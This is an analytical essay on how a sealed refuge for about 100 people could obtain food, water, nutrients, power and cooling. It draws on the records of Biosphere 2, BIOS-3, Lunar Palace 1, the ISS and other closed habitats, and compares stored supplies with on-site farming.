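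Some of the causes were fixable. The crew had kept the rice paddies flooded, and toxic gases built up in the water. When they let the fields dry out for three months, the next rice crop did very well. Root disease also damaged the wheat and sorghum. The main limit was light, which was 20 percent lower in January and February 1993 than a year earlier. Silverstone and Nelson compare three wheat crops. The crop that received the least light got 6.4 moles per square metre per day and yielded 0.04 kg per square metre. The crop that received the most got 16.4 moles and yielded 0.24 kg, six times as much grain for about two and a half times the light.

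Farming, animal care, food processing and cooking took about 45 percent of the crew's time. Nelson and colleagues had put the figure at about a third during the first year, but they seem to have left out cooking. *The Plight of the Martian Farmer* (Cegłowski, 2026) gives three quarters, including cleaning up after meals, but the crew's own figure is probably more reliable than an essay written three decades later. Assuming a ten-hour working day, 45 percent is 36 person-hours a day for the crew of eight. Processing was awkward at this scale because laboratory machines were too small and farm machines too large. The fastest way to hull dried beans was to hit a sack of them with a mallet.

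### Living on a short diet

How little the crew ate is hard to establish because the sources disagree. Walford, their physician, put the average for the first six months at 1,780 kcal a day. Silverstone and Nelson's monthly figures average 2,050 kcal for the same period, and only the first month was close to 1,780. *Calorie restriction in biosphere 2* (Walford and MacCallum, 2002) gives a range of 1,750 to 2,100 kcal for seven eighths of the two years, but Silverstone and Nelson's figures fall below 2,100 in only six of the 24 months. Their figures are probably better because Silverstone weighed and recorded each day's food before it went to the cook, although they leave out whatever people took for themselves. Cegłowski retells crew member Jane Poynter's confession to eating a handful of monkey chow and cooking sorghum in secret at night.

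The crew's weight loss gives a rough estimate of how much food they needed. Each person lost about 10 kg on average in the first six months, which implies a shortfall of about 425 kcal a day at the usual conversion of 7,700 kcal per kilogram of body weight. Adding this to their daily intake of 2,050 kcal suggests that they needed nearly 2,500 kcal a day to keep their starting weight. The farm's 1,823 kcal would have covered about 74 percent of that. The familiar figure of 80 percent is the farm's share of what the crew ate, which was too little at first. Their combined weight reached its lowest point after a year, at 18 percent below the start, and then rose a little.

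Walford had long studied calorie restriction in animals as a way to slow ageing, and the poor harvests allowed him to study it in eight people. In six months, average cholesterol fell from 191 to 123 mg per decilitre, blood pressure from 109/74 to 89/58 and fasting blood sugar from 92 to 74 mg per decilitre. Walford and MacCallum found that insulin fell by 42 percent and white blood cells by 31 percent over the full two years. Most of the changes resembled those in rodents and monkeys on restricted diets.

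They conclude that everyone stayed in excellent health, with a high level of physical and mental activity throughout. That can hardly be true of the weeks when oxygen was lowest. Both were also subjects of the study. It had no comparison group, and the falling oxygen makes it harder to attribute every change to diet. The results are still good evidence that healthy adults can work for two years on a sparse but varied diet. But they do not cover children or pregnant women, whom a refuge meant to repopulate the world would have to feed. Equal portions suited some people better than others. The heaviest man went from 94.5 to 67.5 kg in a year, while the lightest woman went from 52.7 to 42.8 kg in six months.

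Fat was scarce, at 32 grams a day or 13 percent of calories. Peanuts were the main plant source, and the animals added little. Four female goats together gave 1.14 kg of milk a day. The chickens laid about 250 eggs in two years, or one per person every three weeks. The pigs lost weight on a leafy diet, and the crew got rid of them. Animals supplied 8 percent of the calories grown. The diet contained 19 percent of the recommended vitamin B12 and 1 percent of the vitamin D, and the glass blocked the ultraviolet light that skin needs to make vitamin D. The crew had supplements for both.

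The crew of the second mission ate better. Marino (1999), in *The agricultural biome of Biosphere 2*, reports 2,200 to 2,400 kcal a day and markedly higher crop yields, and credits experience and improvements after the first mission. Before the second mission, the team added lamps in the most shaded areas, more planters in the basement, a larger threshing machine and new crop varieties. The season must also have helped, because the mission ran from March to September and missed the darkest months. A mission that included winter would have tested the improvements much better.

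### What lamps changed

By the standards of traditional farming, Biosphere 2 did well. Marino finds that it outproduced fertile land in the most efficient agrarian communities, despite dim light and heavy pest damage. Habitats with lamps needed far less land:

| Habitat | Crew and duration | Growing area per person | Share of food grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosphere 2, 1991–93 | 8 people, 2 years | 250 m² | 82% of calories |
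| BIOS-3, 1983–84 | 2 people, 5 months | 32 m² | about half |
| Lunar Palace 1, 2014 | 3 people, 105 days | 23 m² | 55% of dry weight |
| Chinese astronaut centre, 2016 | 4 people, 180 days | 65 m² | 55% of dry weight |
| Lunar Palace 1, 2017–18 | 4 people, 370 days | 30 m² | 73% of dry weight |
| CEEF, Japan | 2 people, 28 days | 75 m² | 92–95% of dry weight |

The Japanese result is the highest but is little evidence of endurance. Wheat and rice take longer than 28 days to ripen, so any grain the crew harvested came from plants already growing when they entered.

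The farm in Biosphere 2 yielded about 7 kcal per square metre per day. The harvest lists for BIOS-3 suggest roughly 40, and Lunar Palace 1 managed about 50 if its home-grown food was as rich in calories as the rest. For wheat alone, the Biosphere 2 crop that received the most light yielded 2 grams of grain per square metre per day, and BIOS-3 yielded 12.5. The best crop described in Salisbury and Bugbee's *Plant Productivity in Controlled Environments* yielded 24 grams, which they put at five times a good field yield. Hawkins (2023) finds that some crops yielded up to ten times more in NASA's growth chambers than in Biosphere 2, mainly because they received more light. NASA's wheat received about 71 moles of light per square metre per day, more than four times as much as Biosphere 2's best-lit wheat. Growing food under lamps takes less land but a great deal of electricity.

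Different crops need different lighting schedules. The BIOS-3 team left the lamps on continuously, which was fine for wheat. But potatoes need a dark period to form tubers, and the crew harvested 22 grams a day instead of the planned 250. The Lunar Palace 1 team kept one plant cabin permanently lit and the other dark for 12 hours a day.

Some estimates of the land required are smaller. Cegłowski cites a NASA figure of 50 square metres per person and doubles it to 100 for safety. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* describes a 528-square-metre greenhouse that would feed 18 people completely, or 29 square metres each. Lunar Palace 1 had slightly more area per person and still fell a quarter short of feeding its crew, so Cegłowski's 100 square metres looks more prudent. At that figure, 100 people would need a hectare of lit growing area.

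### Meat, oil and mealworms

The usual estimate is that BIOS-3 crews grew about half their food, but this share is uncertain. Salisbury and colleagues put a person's needs at 924 grams of dry food a day, of which 208 had to come from outside, which implies that the crew grew 77 percent. However, the harvest they list for the third run comes to only about 375 grams of dry food per person a day, or 40 percent of the same ration. That ration is also about 50 percent larger than the 620 grams that space planners commonly assume, and the harvest would cover 60 percent of the smaller amount.

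Animal products made up about a quarter of the crew's food by mass. The team decided against raising livestock because animals turn only 2 to 19 percent of the energy in their feed into meat. Instead, they sent in freeze-dried meat once a month, since a vegetarian diet was hardly an option for a Siberian crew. For oil, the crew grew chufa, a sedge with fatty tubers, which yielded about half as much as planned. Crew members stayed within 830 grams of their starting weights, a much better result than in Biosphere 2, but one that depended on regular deliveries.

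Lunar Palace 1 had a similar gap. Its crew grew 35 kinds of plants and met all their needs for plant food, so the 27 percent of their food that came from outside must have been mostly animal products and seasonings. They also raised yellow mealworms on fermented straw and old vegetable leaves. Insects are useful because they can eat what people can't, but these supplied only some of the crew's animal protein. Across the sealed habitats, plant staples were easier to produce than fat, animal protein and a few vitamins, all of which can come from stored supplies.

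### Ten years of food on shelves

At 0.62 kg of dry food per person per day, 100 people need about 226 tonnes for ten years. Stored grain is about 12 percent water, so the food would weigh about 257 tonnes. Packed as densely as wheat, it would fill about 340 cubic metres, slightly more than the interior volume of BIOS-3. At an assumed price of one dollar per kilogram, it would cost about 257,000 dollars, less than 0.2 percent of the cost of Biosphere 2. Careful packaging would multiply the price several times, but the total would still be small.

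Shelf life is the harder constraint. Dry wheat, white rice, beans and sugar can keep for decades in sealed, oxygen-free containers. Food scientists at Brigham Young University baked bread from wheat that households had stored for up to 32 years, and most tasters found it acceptable. Oil, nuts and whole-grain flour go rancid much sooner, often within a year or two at room temperature. Dry food keeps longer in a cool mine than in a warm basement, because the reactions that spoil it typically run two or three times slower for every 10 °C of cooling.

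Stored food loses vitamins before it loses calories. NASA food scientists found that vitamin C and thiamine in prepared space meals could fall to inadequate levels within three years at room temperature. Without vitamin C, people develop scurvy within a few months. At 60 milligrams a day, 100 people need only 22 kg of vitamin C for a decade. Tablets degrade too, so a refuge would benefit from cold storage, spare supplies and a way to grow some fresh food, such as sprouted beans, which contain vitamin C and need almost no light or space.

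Unlike stored food, a farm also supplies oxygen and removes carbon dioxide. In a sealed refuge without plants, 100 people would use about 329 tonnes of oxygen in ten years and turn it into roughly 450 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Making the oxygen by electrolysis would take about 23 kilowatts, and the refuge would also need to absorb or expel the carbon dioxide. The farm's advantage largely disappears if the refuge can filter outside air.

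### How long before a farm is worth building?

Space planners usually compare masses. If a farm's equipment weighs $M$ kilograms per person, replaces $s$ kilograms of stored food a day and uses up $c$ kilograms of supplies a day, it has saved its own weight after

$$t = \frac{M}{365\,(s-c)}\ \text{years}$$

A farm with 30 square metres per person, as in Lunar Palace 1, would have a mass $M$ of 3,000 kg per person if its racks, lamps, pumps and water weighed 100 kg per square metre. Growing 73 percent of the food would replace 0.45 kg of stored food per person a day. Even if the farm used up no supplies, it would take about 18 years to replace its own mass in stored food, excluding the mass of its power plant.

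Real farms use supplies. BIOS-3 needed 350 grams of plant nutrients per person per day, because the team did not return the minerals in burnt straw to the crops. With the 208 grams of imported food, the total was 558 grams, nearly as much as the 620 grams of dry food that would have fed a person without a farm. Setting $c = 0.35$ in the formula raises the break-even time to about 80 years. The Krasnoyarsk researchers later showed that soaking the waste in water recovers many of the minerals, so better recycling would reduce the supplies needed, but a refuge that grows food in nutrient solution has to solve the problem of lost minerals before it closes.

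The case for storage is even stronger on Earth, because trucks can deliver 257 tonnes of food before the catastrophe at little cost. There is no good reason to depend on a farm for a stay of a year or two. For ten years, stored staples with vitamins and some fresh greens seem safer. Jebari considers stays of up to thirty years, which is about the longest that anyone has tested stored wheat and much longer than anyone has tested stored oil. A refuge that has to last for generations would have to grow its own food.

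NASA planned a similar split between packaged and home-grown food for BIO-Plex, its test habitat in Houston. According to *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*, crews would have eaten mostly packaged food with some fresh salad in transit, then grown crops once on the surface of the Moon or a planet. NASA cancelled the project in 2004, before any crew could try the plan there.

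A refuge is also safer with both a farm and stored food. The grain harvest in Biosphere 2 halved from one year to the next, so a group living entirely from its own crops would want at least a year's food in reserve. A group living from stores would want to keep a small farm going from the start, because seeds lose viability and people need practice at farming. If the refuge is permanently occupied, residents can eat the oldest food and replace it while supplies are still available from outside.

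### Food without sunlight

Microbes and chemical reactors can make food from electricity without plants. David Denkenberger, who helped propose surface-independence, has argued for years that such foods could feed people if soot from a nuclear war blocked the sun. An underground refuge gets no sunlight, so the same methods could help there.

The best-developed method uses bacteria that get their energy from hydrogen. Electrolysis splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the bacteria take in the hydrogen, some of the oxygen, carbon dioxide and ammonia. Operators then dry the cells into a powder that is typically well over half protein, a form of single-cell protein (protein from microbes grown in tanks). Producing a kilogram of dry cells uses about 0.44 kg of hydrogen and 1.9 kg of carbon dioxide. It also leaves about 1.5 kg of spare oxygen from the electrolysis, roughly what people use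 to metabolize a kilogram of the powder. The system could therefore renew air as well as make food, much as plants do.

Sugar and fat can come from hydrogen and carbon dioxide through chemistry. The overall reaction for glucose is

$$6\,\text{CO}_2 + 12\,\text{H}_2 \rightarrow \text{C}_6\text{H}_{12}\text{O}_6 + 6\,\text{H}_2\text{O}$$

At 6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of oxygen, electrolysis uses about 48 for each kilogram of hydrogen. That sets a minimum for the electricity each food requires. For comparison, a pinto bean crop in a sealed test chamber gave 3 grams of beans per kilowatt-hour of lighting:

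| Food | Electricity per kg of dry food | Share of the electricity that becomes food energy |
|---|---|---|
| Pinto beans under lamps | about 330 kWh (measured) | 1.2% |
| Hydrogen-fed bacteria | at least 21 kWh | at most 22% |
| Synthetic fat | at least 17 kWh | at most 60% |
| Synthetic sugar | at least 6.4 kWh | at most 68% |

The minimum electricity figures cover only hydrogen production. Stirring, drying, purification and failed reactions would add to them, and real factories making fat and sugar would be far less efficient than the theoretical limits. Modern LEDs would also grow more food per unit of electricity than the bean trial did, perhaps two or three times as much. Even so, the bacteria could plausibly make several times as much food as the beans from the same electricity.

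In 2024 the Finnish company Solar Foods opened a factory near Helsinki with a planned capacity of 160 tonnes of bacterial powder a year, about seven times the dry food that 100 people eat in that time. Living on the powder alone would be unsafe, because too much protein makes people ill and the nucleic acids in bacteria raise uric acid, which can cause gout and kidney stones. If protein were limited to about a third of calories, the powder could make up no more than roughly half the diet.

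People ate synthetic fat during the Second World War, when a German plant made margarine from paraffin derived from coal. In 2025 the Californian company Savor began supplying restaurants with a synthetic butter. Synthetic sugar is less developed. The simplest chemical route starts from formaldehyde and produces a mixture that includes toxic compounds. In 2021 researchers in Tianjin made starch from carbon dioxide and hydrogen in the laboratory, but most of the steps used enzymes, which a refuge would also have to store or make.

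There is no public record of a crew in a sealed habitat living mainly on any of these foods. A refuge would need to scale a factory down to serve 100 people, keep unwanted microbes out of its tanks, and supply it with ammonia, minerals and spare parts for years. Bacterial protein could already complement stored grain and sugar, but the dry beans it would replace are cheap and keep for decades, so the refuge would need the tanks only after the beans ran out.

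## Water, waste, pests and species loss

Crews in sealed habitats have recycled water better than any other supply. The substances dissolved in it cause more trouble, because salts build up in the water and nutrients that crops need end up in straw and sewage.

### The water loop

In habitats that grow crops, the plants do most of the purifying. Their roots draw up water and their leaves release it as vapour, leaving most of the dissolved matter behind. The vapour condenses on cold surfaces as nearly pure water. The crops in Lunar Palace 1 released 724 litres a day, about ten times the 74 litres that the crew of four used. Washing water and treated urine went to the crops, and the crew drank the condensate after filtering it, disinfecting it with ultraviolet light and boiling it.

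BIOS-3 recycled its water in a similar way. The crew returned most of the condensate to the crops, boiled their washing water, and passed their drinking water through ion-exchange filters before adding iodide, fluoride and other salts for health and taste (Nelson, Dempster and Allen, 2009, *The water cycle in closed ecological systems*).

Biosphere 2 held about six million litres of water, nearly two thirds of it in the ocean and marsh. The air held only about 2,000 litres at a time, which was replaced roughly every four hours. Vapour condensed on cooling coils and, in winter, on the glass. Dempster (1999), in *Biosphere 2 engineering design*, attributes the assured water supply to the sealing, since water that cannot leave has to collect somewhere inside. Leaking 10 percent of the air in a year would have removed only about 200 litres of water.

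The International Space Station grows almost no crops, so machines recycle its water. In 2023 NASA announced that the station's American segment had reached 98 percent water recovery, up from about 93 percent. The gain came from a dryer that extracts water from the brine left after distilling urine. The distiller had clogged in its early years, when calcium from the astronauts' weakening bones combined with sulfate from the acid used to preserve the urine. Operators recovered less water until engineers changed the acid.

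| Habitat | Water recycled | Human waste |
|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3 | over 90% | Crops received some urine; the crew dried the faeces and sent them out |
| Biosphere 2 | nearly all | Wetlands treated it, and the water went to the farm |
| Lunar Palace 1 | 100% | The crew distilled urine, fermented faeces and stored some residue |
| International Space Station | 98% | Machines distil urine; faeces leave on cargo ships that burn up |

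At NASA's figure of about 3.8 litres per person per day, 100 people would lose 28 tonnes of water over ten years at 98 percent recovery, or 97 tonnes at 93 percent. A 100-cubic-metre tank would cover either loss. Water recycling is therefore a solved problem for a refuge as long as the machines run, and a refuge with a clean well has little need to recycle.

### Nitrogen, phosphorus and salt

Adults excrete nearly all the nitrogen and phosphorus they eat, mostly in urine. Bacteria break down the urea in urine to ammonium, and other bacteria turn this into nitrate, which crops absorb readily:

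$$\text{NH}_4^+ + 2\,\text{O}_2 \rightarrow \text{NO}_3^- + 2\,\text{H}^+ + \text{H}_2\text{O}$$

An adult excretes about 12 grams of nitrogen a day. Converting it all to nitrate takes about 55 grams of oxygen, or 6 percent of what the same person breathes.

Biosphere 2 came closest to closing the nutrient loop, and Allen and Nelson list complete recycling of human and animal waste among its aims. Sewage spent about four days in tanks without oxygen, where microbes began to digest it, and then about three days in 41 square metres of planted wetland. The treatment removed over 75 percent of the biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of degradable matter in water. The treated water carried its remaining nutrients to the farm. Over two years the wetland also grew about 1,210 kg of dry plant matter, which the crew fed to the animals. Nelson and colleagues say soil was used partly because waste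 could be returned to it and partly because it saved prepared nutrient solution. The crew never switched on the ultraviolet lamps for disinfecting the treated water, because nobody had brought in an infectious disease. A refuge that admits people later could not rely on staying free of such diseases.

The crew of Lunar Palace 1 left more of the loop open, returning the water and nitrogen from urine to the crops but storing the dry residue. The Beihang team reports recovering 7,110 grams of water from 7,130 grams of urine a day, a difference of only 20 grams. That is hard to accept, because urine is about 4 percent dissolved matter, or some 280 grams at that volume. Some of the dissolved matter may have stayed in the recovered water. The team gives a recovery rate for nitrogen but none for phosphorus. It also fed the crops Hoagland solution, a standard mix of mineral salts that the 98.2 percent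 closure figure excludes.

A refuge could manage for ten years without recycling its human waste. Over that time, 100 people would discard about 4.4 tonnes of nitrogen and half a tonne of phosphorus in their excreta, and roughly 12 tonnes of ordinary fertiliser would replace both. At the rate BIOS-3 used plant nutrients, without recovering the minerals in its straw, the same group would need 128 tonnes, so recycling straw matters at least as much as recycling sewage.

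People need sodium but most crops don't, so sodium from urine stays in the irrigation water. When the BIOS-3 team watered wheat with urine, sodium rose in both the water and the plants, though not to unhealthy levels.

In Biosphere 2 the salt came mostly from the soil and moved with the water draining through it. Researchers usually measure salinity by how well a soil solution conducts electricity, in decisiemens per metre (dS/m). Levels below 2 hardly affect crops, levels of 2 to 4 may harm sensitive ones, and levels of 4 to 8 harm most. Near the end of the first mission, researchers tested eight farm plots and found one at 5.9 and the rest at 1.9 to 2.7. After 1995, nine plots measured 5 to 6 and four measured 8 to 10. Nitrate in the irrigation water also rose, from 20 ppm in February 1993 to 40 in March 1994 and 100 by 1995.

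Nelson and colleagues consider whether the soil became saltier because salt kept building up or because the irrigation water changed after new managers took over. They also note that maize, which tolerates salt poorly, grew better in the second mission than in the first. The later managers flushed the soil with low-salt water from outside, which lowered the plots' salinity to between 1.6 and 2.4. To flush its soil this way, a sealed refuge would have to desalinate its own water and then store the salt.

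### What Biosphere 2 lost

In 1996 the ecologists Joel Cohen and David Tilman published the best-known critique of Biosphere 2 in the journal *Science*. They had served on a committee proposing new experiments for Columbia University, the site's new scientific manager. They concluded that nobody yet knew how to engineer a system to give people what natural ecosystems provide for free. Deseret News' *Biosphere's humbling failure hints at nature's mysteries* (1996) quotes Tilman as calling the result "very humbling".

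The critique is best known for reporting that 19 of 25 vertebrate species and all the pollinators went extinct. ecoglobe's *news 11 March 2002* (2002) gives the same numbers, though it wrongly adds that the experiment ended early. Macmillan puts the total loss at more than a third of all plant and animal species, which would be at least 1,000 of the roughly 3,000 the builders counted before closure.

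The figure of 25 vertebrate species cannot include the ocean, because the designers stocked it with about 40 species of fish, according to Nelson and colleagues (1993). The land animals they list are a bushbaby (a small African primate), two skinks, a tortoise, a few birds and more than a dozen frogs and lizards, close to 25 in total. The familiar ratio of 19 in 25 therefore probably describes only land animals. The proportion lost among all vertebrates could have been much smaller or about as high, depending on how many fish species died out.

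Allen and colleagues, scientists on the project, replied that they had overplanted the building on purpose and expected significant species losses for years or even decades. Nelson and colleagues had described the same strategy in print while the first crew was still inside, so this explanation predates the criticism. The designers had traced food chains and tried to give each animal more than one source of food, so that the ecosystem could lose some species and keep working.

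Overstocking is supposed to sacrifice species and preserve the jobs they do, so a long list of extinctions doesn't prove failure. But here every pollinator species died, and overstocking failed to preserve that job. The crew's food supply hardly depended on pollinators, since wheat, rice and most beans pollinate themselves and farmers grow sweet potatoes and bananas from cuttings or shoots. The wild plants were more exposed, and many would have left no seed, although trees can live for decades and some grasses spread by runners.

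The species that died out left room for a few others to thrive. *Ecological dominance by Paratrechina longicornis* (Wetterer et al., 1999) traces the spread of the crazy ant, which lives in disturbed habitats around the world. Surveys in 1990 and 1991 did not find it. By 1993 it was extremely numerous, and in 1996 it made up more than 99.9 percent of the ants that came to bait. It lived almost entirely on honeydew, the sugary waste of scale insects and mealybugs, which also swarmed over the plants. Apart from these sap-suckers, the only invertebrates thriving in 1997 either had armour, like millipedes, or were tiny and lived underground, like mites and springtails.

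The builders had not tried hard to keep local organisms out, because they feared that sterilising the place would favour pests even more. Air and water cycled so fast that an ordinary pesticide would soon have reached the crew, so they relied on predatory insects, soap, sulfur and a bacterium that kills caterpillars. They also spent much time weeding. Morning glory vines climbed over crops and wild plants, and grasses spread through the savanna. Trees grew brittle because there was too little wind to strengthen their trunks.

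The ocean's corals did better. A survey in October 1993 found 863 living stony corals and 123 soft coral colonies. Eighty-seven coral colonies appeared to be new. The crew had helped by adding carbonates to the ocean, because carbon dioxide from the air had at times lowered its pH to about 7.3, compared with 8.1 to 8.3 on natural reefs.

### Many species or few

Engineers and ecologists had disagreed about closed ecological systems since a NASA conference in 1966. One group wanted a few productive species under tight control. The other, inspired by H. T. Odum, wanted many species that would organise themselves. Odum argued that organisms repair and reproduce themselves, so an ecosystem can replace much of the machinery that engineers would otherwise have to build and maintain.

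Small sealed flasks offer some support for Odum's view. In 1968 the biologist Clair Folsome began sealing sea water, sand, algae, microbes and air in flasks of one to five litres. Some of the earliest were still alive 25 years later with only light from outside. They show that a sealed community can recycle its materials for decades, but they did not have to feed anyone or keep particular microbes alive. *Synthetic Ecosystems* (2024) notes more generally that failures in sealed systems have taught researchers how such communities change over time.

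A refuge depends on particular species surviving. In Biosphere 2, the desert turned into scrub after the crew watered it so that its plants would absorb carbon dioxide. *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2* (Nelson, 2018) presents this as self-organisation. The change was interesting to ecologists, but the same process on a farm would be a crop failure. The crew actively managed the wild areas, cutting savanna grasses in place of grazing animals and culling lobsters and parrotfish. Nelson and colleagues wrote that diversity would have fallen without these interventions.

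BIOS-3 and Lunar Palace 1 belong to the other school, whose approach is taken furthest by MELiSSA, a European Space Agency programme that began in 1989. *Cyanobacteria and Algal-Based Biological Life Support System (BLSS)* describes its design as a loop of four compartments. In the first, bacteria liquefy waste without oxygen and release fatty acids, ammonium and carbon dioxide. In the second, bacteria that get energy from light consume the fatty acids. In the third, bacteria turn the ammonium into nitrate, and in the fourth, cyanobacteria and crops use the nitrate and carbon dioxide to make food and oxygen. Each step has its own vessel, so operators can measure, model and adjust it separately. The programme's pilot plant in Barcelona has used rats in place of a crew, and no person has yet lived from the complete loop.

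Losing one species matters a great deal when a habitat has so few. When the Beihang researchers suppressed the wheat in Lunar Palace 1, carbon dioxide rose for weeks. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* adds that small systems need more precise control than the Earth because they lack its large reserves of air and water. Nelson and colleagues argued in 2009 that a habitat with several ecosystems should resist collapse better. Results from Biosphere 2 cannot confirm or refute this, because it differed from the simpler habitats in size, soil and light as well as number of species, and nobody built a second one for comparison.

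The simpler design has a practical advantage for a refuge because the occupants can replace lost species from storage. They can replant wheat from stored seed and restart a tank of bacteria from a frozen culture. The crew of Biosphere 2, by contrast, had no stock to replace their bees or hummingbirds. Soil microbes are the exception, because any farm that composts its waste relies on far more species than anyone can list or store separately.

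SAM (Space Analog for the Moon and Mars), a recent University of Arizona project at the Biosphere 2 site, is a small, sealed and pressurised habitat built around the Test Module, the 480-cubic-metre prototype in which the original team rehearsed. Its researchers want to learn how a crew could move from mechanical life support to plants, starting with a carbon dioxide scrubber and a small hydroponic garden. The first crews, in 2023 and 2024, stayed for about a week, whereas people had lived in the same module for up to 21 days around 1989, with a wetland to treat their sewage. SAM has therefore provided more evidence so far about starting up a habitat than about keeping one going.

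### How long before a slow decline shows?

The best evidence that a habitat with few species can stay stable is the 370-day run in Lunar Palace 1, where the air recovered from each disturbance. A year is a reasonable test of the air's stability because air responds within days or weeks.

Other stores respond much more slowly. If a well-mixed store takes an average time $\tau$ to turn over, then after a lasting change in what flows in, the share of the eventual shift that has occurred by time $t$ is

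$$1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

Water in the soil of Biosphere 2 turned over in about 60 days, so it had adjusted within six months. Water in the ocean and marsh took about 1,200 days to turn over, so it would have completed only 46 percent of any such adjustment after two years and 95 percent after ten. Organic matter in the farm soil was also still falling after three years, from 6–8 percent at the start to 4–6 percent.

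Salt keeps accumulating in the water if nothing removes it. If 100 people each ate 8 grams of stored salt a day, and all of it ended up in 1,000 cubic metres of irrigation water, the concentration would rise by about 290 ppm a year. The crops would look healthy at the end of a one-year trial, but after seven years the water would reach 2,000 ppm, the highest level reported in Biosphere 2's irrigation water in 1995.

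A team that weighed the salt going in and out would detect the imbalance within months instead of seven years. The same is true of phosphorus, potassium and anything else the team thinks to measure. Long runs are needed to reveal problems nobody anticipates, such as the concrete that absorbed carbon dioxide or an ant that took two years to become a plague. A refuge meant to last thirty years would ideally follow a trial of about ten years, and no crewed habitat has run for nearly that long.

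### Does a habitat have to work like the Earth?

Irons and Irons (2023), in *Pancosmorio (world limit) theory of the sustainability of human migration and settlement in space*, argue that a settlement without Earth-like cycles will decline, however carefully it is engineered. On Earth, sunlight evaporates water, the vapour rises and cools, and gravity brings it back as rain. They call such cycles self-restoring because no part of them wears out. A habitat replaces them with pumps and fans that need outside power and eventually break. Irons and Irons infer that supplies will then run out, the population will shrink and people will forget what they knew. They present this as a hypothesis, propose tests for it, and support it with thermodynamics and the history of settlements on damaged land.

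The physical argument that gravity acts as an ideal pump is weaker than it looks, because gravity does no net work on water that rises and falls back to the same height. Sunlight powers the whole cycle. A building can use the same process. In cold weather, water condensed on the glass of Biosphere 2, and gravity carried it through troughs to the storage tanks. Folsome's flasks also count against any version of the theory in which small size itself is the obstacle, although they had the benefit of Earth's gravity and supported nothing larger than algae.

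The point about wear still holds. An underground refuge has no sun or rain, so machines must move all its air and water, and each machine will eventually fail. These failures need not be fatal, because the people inside can repair or replace a pump. A refuge meant to last thirty years needs only enough spares, but the theory concerns settlements that last indefinitely, which would have to make their own pumps.

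## Power, heat, machines and spare parts

The pumps, fans and lamps in a sealed habitat need electricity, and all the large habitats got theirs from outside. Biosphere 2 has an energy centre next to the enclosure, with a main natural gas generator and a diesel backup. BIOS-3 used hydroelectric power, and Lunar Palace 1 used grid electricity in Beijing. Material closure doesn't count energy, so a habitat can reach 98 percent closure while depending completely on a power station.

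Biosphere 2's *Energy and Water* page lists annual consumption of 6 million kilowatt-hours for the enclosure and 5 million for the energy centre, which together average about 1.3 megawatts. Cooling is a heavy load because sunlight can bring 7.5 megawatts of heat through the glass. According to Biosphere 2's *Our Mission* page, a power failure on a sunny summer day could irreparably damage the ecosystems within 20 minutes. A buried refuge would have more time because a power failure would also turn off the lamps that heat it.

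### The power cost of lamp-grown food

Gitelson, Terskov and colleagues (1989), in *Long-term experiments on man's stay in biological life-support system*, describe the five-month run in which two people lived in BIOS-3. They had 63 square metres of crops under lamps that stayed on day and night and gave 130 watts per square metre of light that plants can use. Per person, that comes to

$$\frac{63 \times 130}{2} \approx 4{,}100\ \text{watts}$$

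If lamps turn half their electricity into usable light, lighting crops takes 8.2 kilowatts per person, or about 0.82 megawatts around the clock for 100 people. The best modern LEDs convert somewhat more than half. If the lamps in BIOS-3 used most of the 400 kilowatts available, only about 2 percent of that electricity reached the crops as usable light.

That farm grew only about 60 percent of the usual ration, so growing the full ration at the same yield would take nearly 1.4 megawatts.

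Machines that only renew air and water use much less power than growing food under electric light. Harper, Neal and colleagues estimate in *Life Support for a Low-Cost Lunar Settlement* that life support on the International Space Station uses about 300 watts per crew member, which would be 30 kilowatts for 100 people. They conclude that growing food is practical only where sunlight or power is abundant. Making food without light would probably use more power than renewing air and water but less than growing crops under lamps.

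### Power for ten years without deliveries

A refuge supplied with stored food might need only 1 kilowatt per person, an assumed figure that covers all uses, including cooking, lighting and ventilation. For 100 people over ten years, that is 8.8 million kilowatt-hours. Diesel generators would burn about 2.4 million litres of fuel to produce it. The fuel would weigh about 2,000 tonnes, eight times as much as the food. Lighting a farm like the one in BIOS-3 would take another 19 million litres.

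Burning 2,000 tonnes of diesel also uses about 6,800 tonnes of oxygen, some twenty times what 100 people breathe in ten years, so a diesel-powered refuge can't be sealed. Stored diesel degrades too, a problem that Antarctic stations limit with regular deliveries.

Solar panels need no fuel. Supplying an average of 100 kilowatts would take roughly 500 to 700 kilowatts of panels in a sunny place, plus batteries for the night. But the panels have to be on the surface, where outsiders can see them, and soot from a nuclear war could dim the sun for years. Wind turbines are just as visible. A small hydroelectric plant can run for decades, but somebody has to go outside to clear its intake.

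Geothermal power is easier to hide. Since 2006, a resort at Chena Hot Springs in Alaska has generated a few hundred kilowatts from water at only about 74 °C. But few places have hot water close to the surface, and minerals in the water can clog wells and heat exchangers.

The other candidate is the small nuclear reactor that Jebari proposed. American Virginia-class submarines carry enough fuel for about 33 years, but shipyards overhaul their other machinery during that time. From 1960 to 1963 the US Army ran a reactor of about 1.5 megawatts at Camp Century, a base in tunnels in the Greenland ice sheet. The reactor worked, but the moving ice kept squeezing the tunnels and the army eventually abandoned the base. For a sealed refuge that grows its own food, reactors and geothermal plants are the only realistic power sources, and both need specialists among the residents.

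### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. Crops store about 1 percent of it as food energy, and people turn that into heat too when they eat. A buried refuge can send this heat to the surface or release it into rock, groundwater or ice, as Baum and colleagues suggest.

Military engineers studied similar options during the Cold War. *Analyses of Heat Dissipation Techniques for Protective Shelters* (Stephenson and Herndon, 1963) compared seven ways to cool a 100-person shelter, including buried pipes, crushed rock, well water and stored ice. *Waste Heat Disposal*, a chapter of an American military design manual, requires hardened sites to store their own coolant because an attack could cut off a river, pond or shallow aquifer.

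Rock can hold a great deal of heat but carries it away slowly. If a long pipe or tunnel of radius $r$ releases $q$ watts per metre, its wall warms after time $t$ by approximately

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{q}{4\pi k}\left[\ln\frac{4\alpha t}{r^2} - 0.58\right]$$

where $k$ is the conductivity of the rock (about 2.5 watts per metre per degree) and $\alpha$ measures how fast warmth spreads through it (about $10^{-6}$ square metres per second). A borehole 15 centimetres wide that may warm by 20 °C can release about 54 watts per metre for ten years. The boreholes would have to be tens of metres apart, or they would heat each other.

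| Where the heat goes | Stored food, 100 kW | Farm lamps alone, 820 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater, warmed by 10 °C | 2.4 litres a second | 20 litres a second |
| Boreholes in dry rock, warmed by 20 °C | 1.9 km | 15 km |
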